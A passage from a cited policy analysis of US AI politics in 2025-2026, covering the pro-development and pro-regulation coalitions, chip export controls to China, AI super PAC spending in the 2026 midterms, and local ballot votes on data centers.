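Some rules would be even harder on open models. Only companies that rent out access could comply with a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. Such a law would amount to a ban on open releases, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Legislators can avoid part of this problem with thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would reserve its heaviest duties for the largest developers and spare start-ups. Training a frontier model also costs so much that few companies could compete even without any rules. And if regulation reliably protected incumbents, Meta and Google would probably welcome more of it. The argument is strongest against licensing and rules that apply equally to companies of every size, but weak against rules that apply only to the largest.

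### The two sides compared

The people who want stronger rules, from the AI safety faction to the MAGA populists, have never all belonged to one alliance either.

| | For faster development | For stronger rules |
|---|---|---|
| Members | No list exists; a few very large companies and donors dominate | Far more groups; 313 organizations endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alone |
| Money for the 2026 elections | Two networks raised about $186 million by September; super PACs had spent $27.9 million by November 6 | Super PACs had spent $44.4 million by November 6, much of it from Anthropic |
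| Access to government | Investors' and companies' former colleagues hold White House posts | None in this White House, in Gage's view; allies in Congress and the states |
| If Congress passes nothing | Companies keep building, but state laws stand | States keep regulating, but no federal limits exist |
| What members must agree on | Little, to stop a federal rule; a full text, to override the states | Little, to stop preemption; a full text, to pass a federal rule |

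The alliance has unusually direct access to the government. Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen's firm, and Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, a company with large military contracts. Both can act as brokers between AI companies and the government. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

Blocking a law is easier than passing one, which helps the pro-development side oppose regulation, but that side has to pass a law to preempt state AI laws. Even with the White House's support, it could not get preemption into the defense bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) quoted the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, saying that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Trump's executive order that month was a way around Congress.

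### The split on the right

The tech right and the MAGA populists both supported Trump in 2024 but were quarreling in public within months of his return to office. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) reports that Miller told Sankar the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism" and accused it of planning for mass unemployment.

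Michael Toscano, who also spoke there, objected to the argument about China. He said its proponents were asking Americans to give up everything to beat China, including a happier future for their children. He also suggested that conservatives work with labor unions. In his closing speech, Steve Bannon accepted that AI could have "tremendous upsides", but said he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. The audience applauded, but they were committed national conservatives, so their applause is weak evidence of what most Republicans thought.

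In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies acted on this hostility by signing a letter, organized by Humans First, that asked the president for an executive order requiring the government to test the most powerful AI models and approve them before release. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, the signers included Bannon, Miller, Toscano and about three dozen church leaders. The signers compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which nobody may use or sell without official checks.

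Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The signers wanted to make this access compulsory and let officials refuse approval. Curi reported that the prevailing view in the White House was the opposite, and that even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval.

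The signers took care to oppose the policy without opposing Trump. They praised his "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership", said America should lead the world in AI, and blamed "unelected elites" in the companies. They also asked for an executive order, which would let him take the credit.

"Trump allies" doesn't quite describe the whole group, though. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI among the signers. The White House Accord that September included outside auditors but gave the government no power of approval, so the signers got a voluntary version of part of what they wanted. Their letter may have had little to do with this, because the summer's hacking incidents and the companies' own appeals came between the letter and the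 Accord.

The quarrel continued in July, when Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, reported for Fox News that Humans First had recruited Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests against data centers. In September, Joe Allen debated the investor Joe Lonsdale before a crowd that Smith (2026) called hard-right in *AI loses a Dallas debate*. Allen objected to AI in terms his audience used every day, describing a data center as an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already "invaded other companies".

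### Chip exports to China

The dispute over chips divides the pro-development side more deeply, because its members disagree about what it takes to beat China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The most powerful models need huge numbers of these chips, and China can't yet make enough.

Sacks and Nvidia think America gains by selling AI chips to China, because China would then depend on American technology and the revenue would go to American companies instead of Huawei. Supporters of controls answer that China intends to replace American chips in any case and would use the imports to catch up in the meantime. A Chinese industry leader quoted in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) more or less agreed, saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Nvidia also has an obvious financial interest, since it could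 earn as much as $50 billion from a year of AI chip sales to China, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*.

Party affiliation has been a poor predictor of positions on this issue for some time. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported in January 2025 that Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell had jointly warned the Biden administration against "draconian restrictions". The two later fought each other over state AI laws.

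| Date | Decision | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration bans sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under the limits | Supporters of controls |
| July 2025 | It reverses the ban | Nvidia |
| October 2025 | The Senate passes the GAIN AI Act as part of the defense bill | Supporters of controls |
| December 2025 | Congress drops the act; Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 percent going to the Treasury | Nvidia |
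| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets terms for H200 sales | Nvidia, with conditions |
| January 2026 | A House committee approves the AI Overwatch Act, 42 to 2 | Supporters of controls |
| December 2026 | The House puts three chip bills in its final defense bill | Supporters of controls, if it becomes law |

Phenomenal World (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to lift the H20 ban. Former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

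The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because they buy the chips and compete with Chinese companies for them, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. They were thus lobbying against Nvidia, another member of the pro-development side. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, also backed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, cited the need to "keep the U.S. ahead on AI development", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia called the bill's supporters "A.I. doomers", which surprised the Republicans among them. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, called it an "America First" measure on Bannon's show.

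CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* made a serious case against the act. It argued that American buyers faced no shortage, and that the paperwork could slow deliveries to them as well as to foreign buyers. But the White House decided the outcome. Curi reported in November 2025 that the White House legislative office had joined Sacks's effort to keep the act out of the defense bill, which left the act almost no chance.

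The January 2026 rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the chip's American sales. Khawam reports that this could still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year.

The AI Overwatch Act would regulate chip exports much like arms sales. Under the version the House committee approved, the administration would have to tell Congress 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China, and Congress could pass a resolution to stop the sale. But the president could veto that resolution. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under a similar law, and none has blocked a sale. The bill's flat ban on selling more advanced chips, including Nvidia's best Blackwell models, would matter more than this review power.

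Republicans on the committee were willing to limit Trump's power over chip exports but not to criticize how he had used it. The chairman, Brian Mast, presented his bill as continuing the president's own policy. The committee then rejected, along party lines, a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales endanger national security, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). About a dozen conservative influencers had attacked the bill within two days of one another in very similar words, and two of their posts contained the same typo. Nobody has established who was behind the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

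The bill gained support in November 2026, when Huang briefly lost his job after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies she is a spy. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted the House speaker, Mike Johnson, on "a developing consensus" for limiting exports. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had followed the law. Republican senators attacked him even though Trump had called him twice during his absence, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

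By December 9, the House's final defense bill included the AI Overwatch Act, a second bill requiring companies to track where their chips go, and a third aimed at chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The ban on Blackwell-class sales would last at least 18 months, whereas in January supporters had expected at least two years. Congress had not yet given the defense bill final approval.

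### What would end the alliance over chips

People who want America to win the race and people who want to slow it both support these controls, despite their opposed goals. Their alliance resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that here both partners may be equally sincere.

China hawks and safety advocates disagree about how to use a lead. Suppose American companies are 6 months ahead of China, and controls would extend that to 18. A China hawk wants to keep all 18 months and use them to gain a military and economic advantage. A safety advocate wants to spend perhaps 12 of them testing models and developing them more slowly. The two have no reason to argue until the controls are in place. After that, each month spent on caution shortens the lead the hawk wants to keep.

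A serious proposal to slow AI development at home would therefore divide them, and a treaty might too. China would probably want chips in return for accepting limits on its AI. A safety advocate could see that trade as a good use of the chip controls, while a hawk would see it as giving away the lead. Bannon and Sanders had already split along these lines in September.

Some people worried about superintelligence oppose the controls for a related reason. On a forum for effective altruists, *alesziegler's quick takes* argued that treating China as an outcast reduces its incentive to behave well, and that China is unlikely to accept a subordinate position in AI. Others replied that countries give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before one, and that China has already absorbed the insult of the controls. Neither side could offer much evidence of what China's leaders would do.

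Safety advocates also take a risk by using the hawks' language. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that before the January vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republicans a fact sheet to argue that the bill would strengthen Trump's AI plan. This was sensible lobbying, but a senator who hears from safety groups that staying ahead of China matters most can later quote them against a slowdown.

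The alliance could also end because it succeeds. If the defense bill becomes law, its supporters will no longer share that demand. They may still stay together for some time, because they would have enforcement to work on, and a partial ban would leave the H200 in dispute.

### Whether the pro-development side is sturdier

The pro-development side has some lasting advantages. Its most active members are few and already know one another, and most of them would accept Congress doing nothing. Its opponents have to keep unions, churches and MAGA figures in one coalition, even though they may dislike being seen with each other.

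The alliance's record is mixed, though, and the pattern of wins and losses helps distinguish between three possible explanations. Self-interest explains who joins and where they split. Nvidia sells chips and wants the Chinese market, while Microsoft and Amazon buy chips and don't want to compete with Chinese customers for them. Self-interest explains less about libertarians or officials like Krishnan, who seem to believe what they say.

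Money explains less of these outcomes than one might expect. The companies were rich in every one of these fights, including the one over state laws, which they lost 99 to 1. Nvidia kept chip limits out of the defense bill in December 2025 but apparently could not in December 2026, although it was still rich.

The explanation based on office fits the record better. The coalition won when Trump could decide by himself, as with the H20 and H200, and when the White House helped it keep a provision out of a larger bill. It lost when it needed Congress to pass something. But a handful of cases can't settle the question, and the events of late 2026 are especially hard to interpret. Trump still supported Huang, yet lawmakers of his own party moved against Nvidia after a spy scandal and a bad election for Republicans. Those lawmakers also had public opinion on their side. In a Reagan Institute survey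 cited in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced chips to China and 36 percent opposed them.

If the coalition depends mainly on holding office, it should weaken under a president who doesn't share its aims. The companies would probably adapt, since they can seek favor with whoever is in power and would still want light regulation. Sacks and Krishnan would lose their posts, and the coalition would lose the connection they provide between investors and government. The construction unions would support data centers under any president as long as there was money to build them.

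## The 2026 elections and the votes on data centers

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The alliance for faster AI development still had supporters in the White House but lost a friendly majority in Congress. This was the first general election in which AI factions spent heavily against each other. Most of this money went through super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

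### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future, the largest network on the tech right, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. But *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that by early October Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation under pressure from tech workers.

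Public First wants both parties to support binding rules for frontier labs. Two former congressmen lead it: Democrat Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Gage. It is unclear how much of that paid for campaigning. According to a forum post from the spring, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, the first $20 million could legally go only to education and public awareness. Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers also gave directly to the network's super PACs.

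Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The two populist groups mostly attack candidates instead. Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money "politically toxic", started in June with $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). An earlier edition of Gage's guide lists an OpenAI employee as the group's largest donor, so people at OpenAI were funding both sides. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy founded Tomorrow Together in September. The group wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry.

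Some critics see less difference between the networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes both OpenAI and Anthropic in "Big AI", a small group of companies and investors trying to shape the rules for their own business.

By November 6, tech-right super PACs had spent $27.9 million for or against candidates, and the safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million. Super PACs filed their post-election reports on December 3, but no new totals for the AI groups had appeared by December 5. Early coverage of those reports focused on President Trump's super PAC. According to Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), it had spent $471 million, more than six times what all the AI groups together had spent by November 6.

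The $27.9 million probably understates the tech right's effort. Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million by October and finished with just over $20 million left. Even allowing for Brockman's $25 million, most of its money went to something other than reported spending on candidates. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

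### The New York 12th district primary

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress in New York City, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier models. Groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent $21.3 million to support him, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent, in a race with eight candidates.

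Bores's supporters disagreed about many things. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million. Another $3.4 million came from a group backed by the cryptocurrency founder Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against AI money, added $395,000. A single candidate can unite such donors much as a single bill can, because they only need to agree on who should win.

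Gage points out that Bores's side outspent the industry by 2.6 to 1 and still lost, and thinks the race is better evidence about the limits of AI money in general than about the industry's money. But that ratio leaves out Michael Bloomberg, who put roughly $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide, and gave no reason connected with AI. With Bloomberg's money included, Bores's side spent about $21.3 million and the other side about $18.2 million.

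Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat the author of a law it disliked without electing an opponent of such laws. It may have hoped to frighten other legislators. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their leverage in Congress from such fear. But an ambitious state legislator could also notice that writing an AI law had brought Bores $21.3 million in support. In November, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier safety law, won a seat in Congress with Public First's backing.

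The race also accounted for nearly half of the money the safety and populist groups had spent by November 6.

### The general election

The AI groups were more cautious in the autumn. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table gives the main results, as Gage reports them.

| Group | Races that went its way | Races that did not |
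|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Safe seats; Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans |
| Public First, for Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None listed |
| Public First, for Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
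| Guardrails Alliance, against | Jon Husted (Ohio, Senate), Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (Democrat, California) | None |
| Tomorrow Together, against | Husted, Roger Marshall (Kansas, Senate), and four House Republicans | None |

The populists' record of 11 wins in 11 attempts is weak evidence that attacking candidates who take AI money works. Both groups targeted Husted, so the 11 defeats involve ten people, and nine of those were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had a 90 percent chance of losing without the populists' involvement, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39 percent of the time. Results in a wave election are correlated, which makes nine losses more likely.

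The results of the two parties' main Senate super PACs show how strong the wave was. According to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026), which used filings up to November 13, only 3 percent of the Republican group's general-election spending backed a winner, compared with 100 percent for its Democratic counterpart. Differences in the consultants' skill could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

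The sums also make it hard to give the populists much credit. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown beat Husted anyway. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together had put $2.5 million into Ohio and Kansas combined. Brown would most likely have won without that money.

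Gomez's defeat is more interesting because he was a Democrat who lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, so a swing between parties can't explain his loss. But this is only one race, and Gonzales-Torres may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

Leading the Future's losses also don't prove much. Its three losing candidates in competitive races were all Republicans, and many Republicans without AI money lost too. It spent mostly on safe seats, so its wins are weak evidence as well. The crypto industry's main super PAC network advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

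Many voters who saw the ads would not have learned what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and an ad that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". An election fought with such ads is a poor test of voters' opinions about AI rules.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests that the subject mattered, but the question combined two issues, as did the Future of Life Institute's February poll. Researchers would have to compare districts where the groups spent money with similar districts where they didn't to measure the effect of the spending.

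### Whether a group can keep funding both parties

Public First had invested in Republicans to build conservative support for AI safeguards. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its nonprofit announced a $15 million project for that purpose in July. Nearly all the Republicans Public First had backed in the closest races then lost. The exception, Ricketts, also had much richer allies in the crypto super PACs, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

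The losses give donors who want AI regulation an obvious reason to stop funding Republicans. A Republican who loses can't vote for it in Congress, and one who wins could help form a majority that blocks it. In Florida, the safety group Public First backed the Republican, Singer, while the industry group Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Moskowitz. That race would have confused voters trying to work out which party favored AI regulation.

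There is still a good argument for backing candidates from both parties. A group that backs five from each will have some allies in office after a landslide for either party, while a group that backs ten Democrats will have ten in a good year and perhaps none in a bad one. Democrats also can't pass a federal AI law by themselves, however popular it is, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them until January 2029.

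Republicans may also want to regain voters' support on AI. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, urged the party to write the White House Accord into law, in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026). Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has distanced himself from Trump's position, and the Democratic analyst David Shor told a party conference that AI is a rare issue on which voters of both parties support regulation, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

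At the same conference, though, Tomorrow Together's founders described AI regulation as a Democratic advantage for 2028. "I'd rather be us than them," Ganapathy said. The more the populists make AI a Democratic cause, the harder it becomes for Public First to recruit Republicans, who would have to side with the other party. No Republican in the table had both Public First's support and the populists' opposition. The two strategies could coexist in 2026 partly because the groups chose different races, but in a presidential election they all have to take a side in the same race.

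Leading the Future also funds both parties and has the reverse problem, since Democrats may now consider its support a liability. The group says it will return in 2028. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Forty of 41 local votes

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The measures were in ten states and restricted construction in different ways, according to a CNBC story quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the votes were in Ohio, which *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) called the center of the movement.

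Not all 40 places rejected data centers outright. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city's charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved financial and operating conditions for large developers that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Developers could still build in Perry under that measure.

Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry about a project, so these towns were not a random sample. But national polls also find more opposition than support. In an Annenberg survey of 1,320 people last summer, which Gage cites, 61 percent of voters opposed having a data center near their home and 14 percent supported it. Three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans were opposed.

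Voters opposed data centers for different reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use, local control and the speed of AI's expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought such projects for years. People also complained about the water used for cooling, and in Texas, tax breaks made people angry. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organizer in El Paso says that rural voters saw the same officials closing schools and "giving billions to data centers".

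Each complaint suggests a different remedy, and most of the remedies have nothing to do with how AI behaves:

| Why someone votes no | What might change their mind |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | The developer pays for the power and lines it needs |
| Loss of farmland or local control | Another site, or a local veto |
| Water use and pollution | Different cooling and cleaner power |
| Tax breaks | An end to the exemption |
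| Distrust of AI companies, or fear of losing work to AI | Nothing about the building; only rules for AI or the companies |

Jobs can also be a reason to vote yes, and construction unions oppose moratoriums for that reason. Gage notes that the AFL-CIO has not brought its member unions to a common position on AI. Conditions like Perry's might be easier for the building trades to accept because they let construction proceed.

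### Why the majority doesn't carry over

A proposed data center makes coalition-building easy because people with all these complaints only have to decide whether it should be built. Neighbors can oppose it without meeting, agreeing on their reasons or writing a policy. They are a blocking coalition, like the opponents of the 2025 ban on state AI laws, but most of them are ordinary voters who never have to appear beside an embarrassing ally.

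In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 30 oppose a data center because they fear higher bills, 20 because they want to keep the farmland, 10 because they worry about water and 10 because they distrust AI companies, so the project loses 70 to 30. Only the last 10 have given a reason that would also support letting federal officials block a dangerous AI model. The other 60 may well support that too, but their votes on the data center don't show it. The local majority is also fragile. If the developer covers the extra electricity costs and this wins over the 30 who fear higher bills, the project passes 60 to 40.

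Some AI populists think the campaign for AI regulation shouldn't be tied to the fight against data centers. One reason to share their doubts is that a company that loses in one town can build in another and train the same model there. The campaign against data centers also makes opponents of construction workers, though many of them might support rules on AI itself.

Organizers who favor moratoriums see the local fights as leverage. Few people can influence how a lab tests its models, but a town can refuse a building permit, and companies that need the buildings may accept national rules in exchange for permission to build. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bargain of this kind in their March bill on data centers. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures that Gage cites.

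So far, the candidates who benefited from anger over data centers have mostly promised policies that would affect the data centers themselves. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, an exemption that could cost the state about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, called for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. Either could also support strict rules for AI models, but people who voted for them to keep a data center out of their county have not asked for such rules.
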